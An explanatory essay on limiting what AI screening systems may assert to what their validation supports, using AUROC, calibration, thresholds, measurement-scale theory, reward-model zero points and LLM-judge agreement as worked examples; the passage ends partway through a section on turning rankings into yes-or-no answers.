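# Limiting what an AI system may assert to the level its validation supports

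## What makes a claim stronger than the evidence behind it?

An AI system that screens or diagnoses usually produces a number, such as a score for how closely a face resembles a photograph or how suspicious an X-ray looks. It then gives a person a statement, such as "match", "positive" or "harmful request". Developers often test the number in only one way, and the statement can go well beyond what that test supports. A claim limit is a rule that stops a system from making statements stronger than its validation supports. Writing such a rule requires knowing what kinds of statement a system can make and what evidence each kind needs.

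Validation here means testing that shows how well a system's outputs support a stated claim, for stated users, cases and conditions. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, a 2024 guide in the *BMJ*, warns that researchers use the term inconsistently and that readers can wrongly take a "validated" model to be approved for clinical use. The narrower meaning used here has a long history in educational testing. In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, Kane (2013) argued that people validate a proposed interpretation or use of a test's scores rather than the test itself, and that more ambitious interpretations need more support.

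### One score, four statements

In an invented example, a hospital buys software that scores every head scan from 0 to 100 for suspicion of bleeding in the brain. The vendor built it so that radiologists could read the most suspicious scans first. The vendor tested it on 1,000 scans, 100 of which showed a bleed, and scans with bleeds mostly scored higher than scans without. One scan scored 87, the 40th highest score. The vendor could have the software print any of four statements about that scan.

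| Kind of claim | Statement | What it commits the speaker to | What would show it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | "This scan is more likely to show a bleed than a scan that scored 60." | Bleeds are more common among scans scoring 87 than among scans scoring 60 | Over many scans, bleeds turn up as often at 60 as at 87 |
| Categorical | "This scan shows a bleed." | There is blood on this scan | Expert readers or a follow-up scan find none |
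| Probability | "There is an 87% chance of a bleed." | About 87 in every 100 scans with that figure show a bleed | Only 60 in 100 do |
| Causal explanation | "The score is high because of blood along the left side of the skull." | The blood is there, and without it the score would be lower | Someone blanks out that area and the score stays at 87 |

A single case can refute the categorical claim. The probability claim is harder to refute, because if the chance of a bleed is 87%, about 13 in 100 such scans will be clear. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, similarly point out that a well-founded forecast can precede an unlikely outcome. One unexpected result doesn't refute the ranking claim either, and that claim can be sound even when neither of the two scans shows a bleed.

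### What the tests count

The vendor's test measured discrimination, which is how well scores rank positive cases above negative ones. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the share of pairs, each matching a scan that shows a bleed with one that does not, in which the scan with the bleed scores higher, counting ties as half. With 100 scans that show a bleed and 900 that do not, there are 90,000 pairs. If the scan with the bleed scores higher in 80,000 of them and ties in 2,000, the AUROC is (80,000 + 1,000) / 90,000 = 0.90. Random scores would give about 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

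AUROC depends only on the order of a model's scores. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its AUROC was 0.91 in 894 women. If all its probabilities were divided by 100, the AUROC would still be 0.91, but even a woman at extremely high risk would get a probability low enough to steer her away from cancer surgery.

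The division destroys calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Suppose the hospital's software scored 20 scans between 85 and 89 and printed those scores as percentages. About 17 of the 20 should then show a bleed. If only 12 do, the software should have printed about 60%, and the order of the scans doesn't reveal the error. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, built three sets of probabilities for the same 5,000 artificial cases by stretching or shrinking one set of scores. All three had an AUROC of 0.825. In one set, the stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by about 1 percentage point on average; in the other two, the gap was 9 to 11 points.

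Calibration has several grades. The lowest requires the average stated risk to match the average observed risk. A stricter grade requires a match at each stated level, so that 30% of the patients told "30%" have the condition. Since 100 of the 1,000 scans showed a bleed, the hospital's software would meet the lowest grade if its percentages averaged 10%, even if every "87%" was badly off. *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty*, a 2026 review of AI in joint replacement, reports several studies that had evidence for the lowest grade but described it in terms that fit a higher one.

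To get a yes-or-no answer, the hospital needs a threshold, the score above which the software gives a positive answer. Suppose it picks 70 and counts the results on the test scans. The counts below come from a worked example by Baygin and colleagues.

| | Bleed | No bleed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| At or below it | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

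Sensitivity is the share of bleeds that the software flags (80 of 100, or 80%). Specificity is the share of clear scans that it leaves unflagged (810 of 900, or 90%). Positive predictive value is the share of flagged scans that do show a bleed (80 of 170, or 47%), and it depends on how common bleeds are. So if the software printed "This scan shows a bleed" on every scan it flagged, it would be wrong more often than right, despite its high AUROC of 0.90.

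A different threshold would change all of these figures. Baygin and colleagues applied five threshold rules to one set of scores and got sensitivities from 78% to 95%; the positive predictive value was 70% at the low end of that range and 35% at the high end. How to balance the two is a medical judgement, and it affects what a positive answer means. For ADNEX, doctors often recommend a threshold of 10%, which Van Calster and colleagues translate as accepting up to nine unneeded advanced operations for every needed one. A woman just above 10% probably does not have cancer. The threshold can support the categorical claim "high enough risk to justify the operation", but "malignant" is a much stronger claim.

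None of these counts bears on the causal explanation, and a model can score well for reasons other than the one given. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a deep learning model for hip fractures that had an AUROC of 0.78 on test images. When its developers compared fractured and unfractured hips from patients of similar age, sex, weight, pain and history of falls, the AUROC dropped to 0.67. When they also matched cases on factors such as the scanner model and the priority of the imaging order, it dropped to 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. The original score therefore gave little support to the claim that the model was detecting fractures from the bone itself.

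Collecting more cases of the same kind does not fix this, and Mukundan and colleagues show why. Let *p(o)* be the distribution of everything the developer recorded, and let *q(z|o)* be a theory about how those records relate to some hidden cause *z*. Together they give the joint distribution *p(o)q(z|o)*. Summing over *z* gives *p(o)* again, whatever the theory. Theories that disagree completely about the hidden cause can therefore fit the records equally well. For example, a rise in recorded disease cases may mean more infections or better detection. Choosing between the two explanations requires a new kind of evidence or a defensible assumption.

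### Why claims do not form one ladder

These claims can't all be ranked from weakest to strongest in a single order, such as rankings, probabilities, categories, then causes. A home pregnancy test shows one line or two, and a good study can support the claim "pregnant" without supporting any claim about which of two positive results is more certain. The test of the hospital's software supports "this scan before that one", but it doesn't establish that the first scan is abnormal. On a quiet night, the scan at the top of the list may show nothing wrong. Neither kind of claim implies the other, so neither is simply weaker.

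*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (Li, 2026) treats scientific claims as partially ordered, meaning that some pairs of claims have a stronger and a weaker member, while others cannot be compared. It treats evidence the same way. A proof certificate may be the best possible support for a theorem, and an independent replication may be the best for a claim in biology, but neither is better for every claim.

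Good probabilities can also support rankings and categories. If scan A has a 70% chance of a bleed and scan B has a 40% chance, and those figures match the observed frequencies at each level, then A ranks above B. The hospital can also label scans "bleed" once it has chosen a threshold and accepted the resulting errors. Among scans given a 70% chance, three in ten of those labels would be false. Calibration alone does not guarantee a useful ranking, however. If 10% of the test scans showed a bleed, software that printed "10%" on every scan would match the observed frequency exactly but could not rank any scan above another.

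Some categorical claims have the evidence they need. Mukundan and colleagues give the example of detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. The condition has a clinical definition and visible signs, and a 2016 study found that a system detected it with high sensitivity and specificity when compared with ophthalmologists' judgements. That supports the claim "this photograph shows retinopathy that needs referral". Using the system to guide treatment at a particular clinic still needs evidence from that setting.

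A claim can also go beyond the evidence by describing a different property from the one tested. In another of Mukundan and colleagues' examples, an employer has a model that predicts how long people stay in a job. Managers read a low score as a sign of poor diligence and want to reject low scorers automatically. The retention forecast may be accurate, but it does not measure diligence, because people also leave jobs over bad conditions or better offers. Nor does its accuracy show that automatic rejection improves hiring. Kane likewise distinguishes between interpreting a score and using it, since evidence for the interpretation does not carry over to the use. In medicine, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) found that a prediction model can show strong discrimination or calibration after deployment and still harm patients, because treatment decisions based on its forecasts can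 help make those forecasts come true.

### Strength and scope

Even a modest claim can go beyond its evidence if people apply it where that evidence doesn't hold. Li's scheme therefore gives every claim a separate strength, boundary (where it holds) and modal status, such as "possible" or "demonstrated". For example, "This scan is more suspicious than that one" is a weak claim, but if the vendor tested only adults, nothing yet supports it in a children's ward.

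Van Calster and colleagues cite differences between patients, differences in measurement, and change over time as reasons that a single study is only a snapshot. Patients can differ widely even within one specialty. In a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres, 26% of patients at cancer centres had a malignant tumour, against 10% elsewhere. A model's predictions can also become less accurate over time. At the start of a study covering 2001 to 2011, EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery, predicted an average risk of 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By the end, it predicted 7.6% and 2.8% died. Its AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 throughout, so a hospital could have gone on ranking patients with it long after its predicted percentages had become unusable.

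Ranking claims can also be stronger than their evidence, because a model may rank patients well in one group and poorly in another. When researchers tested a model that predicts COVID-19 deaths in 24 groups of patients from 16 countries, the AUROC expected in a new group ranged from 0.63 to 0.87. A model with an AUROC of 0.63 is a poor basis for deciding who gets seen first. A claim limit that covers only the verb ("ranks", "detects"), and not the population, equipment and date, leaves much of the problem unsolved.

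### A licence to speak and confidence in one answer

Systems often attach a confidence score to an answer, and it is easy to mistake that score for a licence to give the answer. A licence applies to a kind of claim and comes from tests on many cases, whereas a confidence score applies to one case and comes from the system whose outputs are in question. If nobody has checked the hospital's scores against observed frequencies, a score of 99 ranks the scan higher than a score of 87 would, but it is no better justification for printing "bleed".

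The scan that scored 99 may really show a bleed. The statement would then be true but still unlicensed, which Li explicitly allows for, since a licence in Li's sense is about warrant, not truth. A system with solid evidence for yes-or-no answers should still withhold one when a scan is blurred because the patient moved, even though its general licence is intact. A high confidence figure also cannot rule out that this patient differs from the tested ones in some unrecorded way, such as an operation last week. A claim limit therefore has to check the kind of claim first and the individual case second.

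### Claims that nobody wrote down

The hospital's screen might imply a claim without containing any sentences. If it puts a red border around every scan above 70, most readers will take the border to mean "bleed". If it prints "87%" beside a scan, they will take that as a probability, even if the manual calls it a "suspicion index". Readers may also take a scan's place at the top of the list as a sign of a bleed, but the list only ranks scans, and one will be at the top even on a night with no bleeds. Li separates the literal claim from the implied one for this reason, and notes that a title or figure can suggest more than the evidence supports even when the literal claim stays within it.

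O'Leary, Hattie and Griffin, in *Actual Interpretations and Use of Scores as Aspects of Validity*, cite evidence that people who use test results have trouble understanding the scores, and argue that a test's validity depends partly on how readers actually interpret its reports. Mukundan and colleagues would require evidence for claims that an interface conveys, because a limitation that appears only in technical documents may have little effect on what people do. Written summaries can also strengthen a claim, as in their example of a medical summary that changes "possible drug reaction" to "drug allergy" and so presents a tentative observation as an established condition.

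### Three questions to put to any claim

*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, offers a test that works for all of these cases. The test is to identify exactly what someone is claiming and what they tested, then check whether the two match.

The brief applies the questions to GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry on which experts with doctorates score 65%. A high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in those sciences. A developer would need to add other fields and open-ended questions to support the claim that the model can answer specialist questions across scientific fields. The claim that the model has general reasoning ability is largely unsupported, because the benchmark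 has no reasoning tasks from outside science and no comparison with established tests of reasoning. These ratings are the brief's own and openly subjective, but they show that the same test result can support one claim well and another hardly at all. Salaudeen and colleagues want developers in critical fields such as healthcare to state, before deployment, which claims their evaluations are meant to support and why the evaluations are good evidence for those claims.

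The hospital's red border means "this scan shows a bleed". The vendor tested how pairs of scans were ordered, using 90,000 pairs, but the claim is about a single scan. The hospital's own count at a threshold of 70 is the right kind of evidence, but it counts against the claim, since 90 of the 170 borders would surround a clear scan. The count does support labeling the border "read first", because nearly half of the scans above the threshold showed a bleed, compared with about one in forty below it.

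## Which statements does a ranking allow, according to measurement theory?

Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, the vendor of the hospital's head-scan software could square every score and divide the result by 100 without changing the AUROC. But a scan that scored 80 would now score 64, and the hospital would stop flagging it if it kept its threshold at 70. The AUROC therefore can't justify a threshold of 70. Measurement theory, which studies what numbers can represent, offers a general way to tell which statements depend on such choices of scale.

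### Four kinds of scale

The standard classification of scales came out of a dispute over whether human sensation can be measured. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide the question. After seven years its members still disagreed, mainly about what counts as measurement. Stevens (1946) replied in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* that measurement takes several forms. The form depends on what people can determine about the things they are measuring, and it limits how they may change the numbers. A transformation is permitted if the new numbers represent the same facts as the old ones.

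| Scale | What people must be able to determine | Permitted transformations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Whether two things are the same | Any relabelling that keeps different classes apart | Numbers on football shirts |
| Ordinal | Also which of two things is greater | Any function that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Also whether two differences are equal | *x′ = ax + b*, with *a* > 0 | Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit |
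| Ratio | Also whether two ratios are equal | *x′ = ax*, with *a* > 0 | Length, weight |

The more ways a scale's numbers can be changed without altering what they represent, the less information they carry. A day at 20 °C is not twice as hot as a day at 10 °C, since the same two days are 68 °F and 50 °F. The rise from 10 °C to 20 °C is twice the rise from 10 °C to 15 °C on either scale, so both scales support comparisons of differences. A score that a vendor has tested only for order is ordinal, even if it is reported to many decimal places.

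### Statements that survive a change of numbers

Later theorists turned Stevens's idea into a definition by which a statement that names no scale is meaningful if it has the same truth value on every permitted scale. *Measured Inference* (Mayo-Wilson, 2025) explains this with heights. "Ada is more than twice as tall as Boris" needs no unit, because it is true in inches exactly when it is true in centimetres. "Ada is three taller than Boris" is nonsense, because three inches and three feet are different heights. For a ranking, the statement's truth value must stay the same under every transformation that keeps the order.

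Take three cases, A, B and C, with scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9. Squaring gives 0.04, 0.16 and 0.81, in the same order.

| Statement | Original scores | Squared scores |
|---|---|---|
| C ranks above B | True | True |
| C is in the top third | True | True |
| Two cases score above 0.35 | True | False (only C does) |
| The average score is 0.5 | True | False (it is about 0.34) |
| C scores more than three times as high as B | False (2.25 times) | True (about 5 times) |

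To be meaningful, a statement must stay true or stay false under every permitted transformation, not just one. The gap between B and C is larger than the gap between A and B in both columns, but another permitted set of scores (0.2, 0.8 and 0.9) reverses that. A ranking therefore can't support the statement that C stands out from the other two. A meaningful statement can also be false, as "A ranks above C" is here.

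The cutoff of 0.35 fails because it stays the same when the scores are squared. If someone squares the cutoff too, to 0.1225, it again separates A from B and C. So a cutoff can work on an ordinal scale if it is defined by something other than a bare number, such as an item in the ranking. "Harder than this piece of quartz" is a meaningful statement about a mineral because the quartz has the same place in the order whatever numbers people use. A hospital could likewise ask whether a scan ranks above a particular reference scan. Before it could use that ranking to report a bleed, it would need to know how many of the scans above the reference scan show one. The AUROC doesn't provide that number, but the hospital could count it from the labelled scans used to calculate the AUROC.

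### Categories need an outside standard

A ranking is enough to support categories, which are at the bottom of Stevens's hierarchy. Anyone who can rank cases can also sort them into "above" and "below". Categories need only a nominal scale, whose one rule is to give members of the same class the same label and members of different classes different ones. Stevens expected many readers to object to calling this measurement at all.

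Two scans that score above 70 share a score range, but labeling both "bleed" is correct only if both show blood, which depends on the patients. The vendor has not linked any score to the presence of a bleed, and this is a better reason for limiting the label than the fact that the output is ordinal. A rule that barred categorical claims just because the output is ordinal would misapply Stevens.

Educational testers have had separate terms for relative and absolute measures since the early 1960s, when the psychologist Robert Glaser was working on tests for people who operate complex equipment. Existing tests showed how trainees compared with each other, but not whether they could do the job. *Limited aspects of reality* (Fulcher and Svalberg, 2013) quotes Glaser as writing in 1963 that norm-referenced measures "depend upon a relative standard" and criterion-referenced measures "depend upon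 an absolute standard of quality". Glaser and a colleague gave the example of a machinist, who can be an apprentice, a journeyman or a master. Each level corresponds to specific tasks that the person can perform, so it is possible for everyone in a class to be a master, or for nobody to be.

"This scan is in the top tenth" is a norm-referenced statement, and "this scan shows a bleed" is a criterion-referenced one. Whether a norm-referenced statement is true depends on what else is in the group. A scan that ranked 40th out of 1,000 in the vendor's test was in the top 4%, but it might rank 50th among 100 scans from a trauma unit. A system that prints "top tenth" should also state the comparison group.

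The two kinds of test also need different questions. Designers of norm-referenced tests choose questions that spread out people's scores, so a question that everyone answers correctly is useless, even if it covers something every competent person must know. Fulcher and Svalberg argue that testers should begin by describing the performance that a score is meant to predict. In their view, attempts to add a criterion-referenced meaning to existing ranking tests have failed for complex abilities such as language competence. This is more worrying for a label such as "harmful" or "competent", whose meaning people must first agree on, than for a scan, where blood is either present or absent.

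### How examiners justify a pass mark

Glaser's original idea did not include a pass mark, and Fulcher and Svalberg regard the later preoccupation with pass marks as a corruption of it. Still, a licensing board has to pass some candidates and fail others. Shepard, in *Standard Setting Issues and Methods* (1980), reviews the ways of choosing the line. One of the simplest is the Angoff method:

1. Judges who know the field picture a candidate who is only just good enough, and discuss what that person can and can't do.
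2. Each judge reads every question on the test and estimates the chance that this candidate would answer it correctly.
3. The judge adds up the chances, and the total is that judge's pass mark.

If a judge puts the chance at 80% for each of ten questions, the pass mark is 8. A stricter judge who puts it at 90% gets 9, and the board has to settle on one figure.

The pass mark comes from a judgement about the job, so it doesn't move if this year's candidates are weak. Gene Glass argued in 1978 that all such methods of setting a pass mark are arbitrary or rest on arbitrary premises, and James Popham replied that a judgement need not be capricious. Shepard accepts that careful judgement helps but doesn't think it fully answers Glass's criticism. Candidates just above and just below the pass mark are almost indistinguishable, so a test that separates strong candidates from weak ones can still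 be a poor guide there. For Shepard, the case for an imperfect pass mark depends partly on whether someone has to make a yes-or-no decision anyway. A licensing board has to make one, but an evaluator comparing school programmes doesn't and has better ways to use the scores.

The Angoff method is hard to apply to an AI score because judges have to read each exam question and picture someone answering it, and a neural network's score of 70 comes with no questions. Doctors can decide how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one missed bleed, but they need scans whose true status they know to find the score that matches that decision. This resembles the Contrasting Groups method, also in Shepard's review, which bases the pass mark on the scores of people whom judges already consider competent or not.

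### The dispute over forbidden statistics

Stevens also argued, more contentiously, that a statistic is inappropriate for a type of scale if its meaning changes under a transformation the scale permits. By this rule, medians and percentiles suit ordinal data, but averages need at least an interval scale. Stevens did not insist on the rule and admitted that averaging ordinal data often gives useful results. Textbooks applied it more strictly, and some printed charts of which test to use with which scale. Many statisticians rejected the whole approach. Their objections matter here because a limit on what an AI system may assert can look like the same sort of prohibition.

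The most famous objection is a story that Frederic Lord published in 1953. *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers* (Zand Scholten and Borsboom, 2009) retells it. A retired professor sells shirt numbers to university football teams from a vending machine. The freshmen complain that the sophomores are laughing at them for having low numbers. A statistician compares the freshmen's average with the average of all the numbers in the machine and finds that an average as low as theirs would hardly ever occur by chance. The professor protests that shirt numbers only tell players apart, so they may not be averaged. The statistician answers that "the numbers don't remember where they came from" and suggests drawing more samples. The professor does so, almost never gets such a low average, and concludes that someone tampered with the machine.

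A forbidden calculation seems to have led to a sensible conclusion, but Zand Scholten and Borsboom reply that the conclusion is about the machine, not the players. The numbers identify players, but they also reflect how strongly someone has biased the machine towards low numbers, and that bias lies on an interval scale. For example, if someone draws alternately from two machines, the average of the draws falls halfway between the averages of the two. The statistician's average is therefore appropriate for a claim about the machine, though it would still be meaningless for a claim about the players' identities. Lord conceded something similar in 1954, writing that anyone who wants a conclusion about a merely ordered property that doesn't depend on the scale should use methods that rely only on order. Zand Scholten and Borsboom would ask whether the inference is valid rather than whether the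 test is admissible.

*Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* (Velleman and Wilkinson, 1993) criticises some statistics packages for making users declare each variable's scale type and then blocking the "wrong" analyses. It describes a reception where guests received raffle tickets numbered from 1 in order of arrival. When 126 won, one guest compared it with her own ticket, using the number as a label. She then remarked that there didn't seem to be 126 people in the room, using it as a count. Another guest, who held ticket 56, used only the order to realise that he had arrived too early to win. All three readings were correct, so scale type depends on the question and on what else people know, and is not a fixed attribute of the data.

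The guest in the raffle story could estimate attendance only because she knew how the organisers had handed out the tickets. A hospital can likewise gain a stronger reading of an AI score by learning what share of scans at each score show a bleed. This is a good reason not to label a system "ordinal" permanently, but it doesn't justify treating the score as a probability before anyone has collected that evidence. Velleman and Wilkinson themselves want analysts who have reached a conclusion to check whether the data can reasonably support the scale that the conclusion requires.

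They also point out that percentages don't fit any of Stevens's types, because they stop at 0 and 100. A probability claim permits no transformation at all, so it is stricter than any claim in Stevens's table. For example, squaring a 30% chance gives 9%, which is a different claim about how many patients are ill.

Mayo-Wilson calls the two camps "libertarians", who think measurement theory places essentially no limits on statistics, and "bureaucrats", who think the scale determines which methods are permissible. In Mayo-Wilson's example, a chief executive asks 50 employees to rate their satisfaction with the company's sexual harassment policies from 1 to 7. Men average 3.2 and women 2.1, and a standard test finds the difference statistically significant. The libertarians are right that the two sets of answers differ, which Mayo-Wilson calls a statistical hypothesis. Measurement theory matters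 when the executive moves from that to a research hypothesis, such as that men and women differ in their attitudes or that women are more likely to leave. The executive needs more than the survey result to draw either conclusion, as the bureaucrats rightly point out.

A ranking can sometimes support claims about more than order, with little or no extra information. If every runner on one team finishes ahead of every runner on another, the first team's average time must be faster, even if nobody used a stopwatch. Similarly, if we had a perfect ranking of 1,000 scans and knew that exactly 100 showed bleeds, we would know that the top 100 were the bleeds. In practice, rankings are imperfect, and nobody knows in advance how many patients are bleeding.

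Lord's story counts against rules that restrict calculation, as do simulations that Velleman and Wilkinson cite, in which treating ordinal data as interval data made little difference in typical cases. These objections don't apply to a claim limit, which restricts what the system tells a doctor about a patient. An engineer may still average risk scores or try fifty thresholds to find out what works. Mayo-Wilson notes that Marcus-Roberts and Roberts took a similar position in 1987, allowing any calculation but holding that only meaningful hypotheses are of scientific interest.

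Two other objections do bear on assertion. Velleman and Wilkinson argue that meaningfulness is a matter of degree, because science works with approximations and treating a slightly miscalibrated instrument's readings as only a ranking discards good information. A claim limit should therefore allow for approximate support, such as a stated margin of error. Hand's *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement* (1996) traces much of the disagreement to rival theories of measurement. In the representational theory, numbers reflect relations among real things, while the operational approach uses numbers to make predictions. Someone who takes the operational view need not believe in a hidden quantity called "suspicion" behind the scan scores, but would still need evidence that a score above 70 predicts a bleed.

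### Reward scores have no natural zero

Language model developers meet the same problem when they train a reward model, a model that scores responses so that developers can steer a chatbot towards the ones people prefer. The training data usually consist of pairs. A person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The standard statistical model for such data, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the rewards *r* of two responses into the chance that people prefer response *i* to response *j*:

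*P*(*i* preferred to *j*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*rᵢ* − *rⱼ*))

Rewards of 2 and 1 differ by 1, which gives a predicted chance of about 73% that a person chooses the first option. Rewards of −7 and −8 give the same chance. Adding any constant *c* to both rewards leaves the chance unchanged, because (*rᵢ* + *c*) − (*rⱼ* + *c*) = *rᵢ* − *rⱼ*. Training adjusts the rewards until the predicted chances fit people's choices, so no number of comparisons can show which constant is right. A reward of zero, or of 5, therefore doesn't mean "acceptable".

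Statisticians set the zero point by convention. The method in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026), for example, requires the scores to sum to zero, so zero marks the average item in the set. If every response in the set is bad, a response that scores zero is an average bad response, and a positive score means only that a response is better than that average.

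The constant can also differ between prompts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that only differences between responses to the same prompt affect training, so the raw reward doesn't measure absolute quality. A reward of 3 for a poem and 1 for a medical answer doesn't show that the poem is the better response. A Bradley–Terry model with a fixed set of items can place them on a shared scale only if a chain of comparisons connects them. Both *ResponseRank* (2025) and *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) discuss this condition.

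If the Bradley–Terry model correctly describes how people choose, its rewards contain more than an order, because a lead of 1 always means a 73% chance of winning. But *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) raises the possibility that no true numerical reward exists beyond the order if people supply only comparisons.

Different data can supply a zero. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, let people reject every response on offer, and they define the score of that choice as 0. The reward for response *y* to prompt *x* becomes

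*R*(*x*, *y*) = ln *P*(choose *y*) − ln *P*(reject all)

If people are as likely to choose the response as to reject everything, the reward is 0. If they are four times as likely to choose it, the reward is ln 4, or about 1.39. A positive reward means that people would typically rather have this response than none, by whatever standard they apply to that prompt.

The new zero is accurate only if the data preserve the rate at which people reject responses. Suppose people see one response at a time and accept 80% of them, and a developer then rebalances the data so that acceptances and rejections are equally common. Under Rho and Lee's formula, this lowers every reward by 1.39. A response that people accept 80% of the time would then score 0, which is meant to indicate an even chance of acceptance.

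The lack of a zero point is a problem in best-of-*N* sampling, a common method in which a system generates *N* responses and returns the one with the highest reward, because that response may only be the least bad. In Rho and Lee's experiments, the number of unacceptable responses that got through more than doubled as *N* rose from 1 to 32. When they used their own reward model to hold back responses below a quality threshold, that number fell by 70%. The experiments used film-review sentiment, which is much simpler to judge than whether a medical answer is safe.

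### Judges that agree on order but not on level

Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, note that a comparison can place A above B but can't express that both are bad, whereas a grade on a scale from 1 to 10 can. Developers now often get such grades from another language model, known as an LLM judge, and then need evidence that the judge's 7 means the same as a person's 7.

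*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) illustrates the risk with a worker experienced in paralegal work who grades five AI-written case summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, where 7 means just good enough to use without edits. A judge grades them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The order is the same, but the worker accepts three summaries and the judge accepts none. The paper also proves that multiplying all the scores within a task by a positive number and adding a constant preserves every comparison in that task but can move the task's average to any value.

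They then compared 33 judge set-ups with ratings by workers with experience in the relevant occupations. In 25 of the set-ups, the judge put at least 60% of pairs in the same order as the workers, counting ties as half, where chance would give 50%. The workers found 61.1% of responses acceptable, while the judges' figures ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%. Only one worker rated each response, so the workers' figure is an imperfect standard, but that can't explain why the judges differed so much from each other.

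Nearly matching the workers' average grade didn't ensure an accurate share of acceptable responses either. One judge's grades were only 0.12 points too high on average, but its share of acceptable responses was 17.3 percentage points too high because it bunched its grades near the cutoff. Lyu and Thompson removed most of the average error by adjusting the judges' scores to fit the workers' ratings, but the adjusted scores still explained at most 8.5% of the variation in individual ratings. Such scores might give a fair average over thousands of responses but be of little use for assessing a single response.

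Rasch models, which come from educational testing, can show where two scales part company. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used one to study how language models rate hate speech. The raters answer ten questions about each social media comment, mostly on five-step scales such as "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The model splits each answer into separate influences:

ln(*Pₖ* / *Pₖ₋₁*) = *θ* − *δ* − *α* − *τₖ*

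*Pₖ* is the chance that a rater picks answer *k*, and *Pₖ₋₁* is the chance of the answer one step milder. The comment's hatefulness is *θ*, the question's difficulty is *δ*, and *τₖ* is the threshold for moving up to answer *k*. The rater's severity is *α*; a rater with a higher *α* needs a more hateful comment before giving the same answer.

Sachdeva and Boudol built one scale from nine language models' ratings and compared it with a scale built from human ratings. The two scales put comments in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.916. Their spacing matched for milder questions, such as whether a comment is insulting, but diverged for dehumanisation, violence and genocide, where a comment had to be much more hateful to get a high rating from the language models than from people. On those three questions, the thresholds between answers were also out of order, so a higher answer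 did not reliably require a more hateful comment. The language models nevertheless agreed well with each other about violence, scoring 0.758 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. A moderation cutoff taken from the human scale could therefore remove different comments when applied to the language models' scale, despite the close agreement on order.

Agreement on level can also improve while agreement on order barely changes. *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (Qin, Jie and colleagues, 2026) compares language models' scores with human reviewers' scores for 7,083 papers submitted to a machine learning conference. It tests ten sets of instructions on one model, DeepSeek-V3.2. Guidance that included choosing the lower rating when undecided cut the average gap from 1.460 points to 0.199. The rank correlation with the reviewers rose only from 0.377 to 0.387, and the typical error on a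 single paper was still 0.942 points. Another set showed the model past score patterns and told it to lower its first rating, usually by about a point. The average gap shrank to 0.052, but the rank correlation fell to 0.321. Someone who checked only the average gap would choose these instructions, even though the model ranks the papers less well with them.

The range of the grading scale can also affect how closely a language model's grades match people's. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports the closest agreement on a scale from 0 to 5 and the weakest on one from 0 to 10. The claim "This judge agrees with human graders" is therefore incomplete until the developer names the scale and specifies whether the agreement is about order, averages or individual grades. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, calls for similar precision throughout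 AI evaluation, with explicit scale types and rules about which transformations preserve a result's meaning.

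## What must be shown before a ranking can become a yes-or-no answer?

Narasimhan and Agarwal (2013), in *On the Relationship Between Binary Classification, Bipartite Ranking, and Binary Class Probability Estimation*, proved that a good ranking can become a good yes-or-no classifier with a suitable threshold, and can yield good probabilities if its scores are calibrated. The right threshold and calibration curve depend on the population, so finding them requires labelled cases from that population, meaning cases whose true status is already known.

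### What the theorem proves

Narasimhan and Agarwal judge each kind of output by its regret, which is how much worse it does than the best possible output for the same population. A ranking's error is 1 minus its AUROC. A ranking with an AUROC of 0.90 has a regret of 0.03 if the best possible ranking would reach 0.93.

A classifier can make two kinds of error, and one may be worse than the other. The theorem assigns a loss of *c* to a false positive and 1 − *c* to a missed case. The 10% threshold for ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, corresponds to *c* = 0.1, because it treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unneeded operation. The classifier's regret is its average loss minus the lowest achievable average loss. For probabilities, regret is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the true one.

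Let *p* be the share of positive cases. With the best threshold for the population,

regret of the classifier ≤ √(2*p*(1 − *p*) × regret of the ranking)

and with the best calibration curve,

regret of the probabilities ≤ √(8*p*(1 − *p*) × regret of the ranking)

Both limits shrink to zero as the ranking approaches the best possible one. If 10% of scans show a bleed and the ranking's regret is 0.005, the first limit is 0.03. When the two kinds of error are weighted equally (0.5 each), that means an error rate at most 6 percentage points above that of the best possible classifier.

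Narasimhan and Agarwal call this a "weak" transfer because the conversion needs information that the ranking doesn't contain. For example, you can't tell from the ranking alone whether the best threshold is 40 or 70. The transfer from good probabilities, which they call "strong", needs no extra information because the best threshold is *c*.

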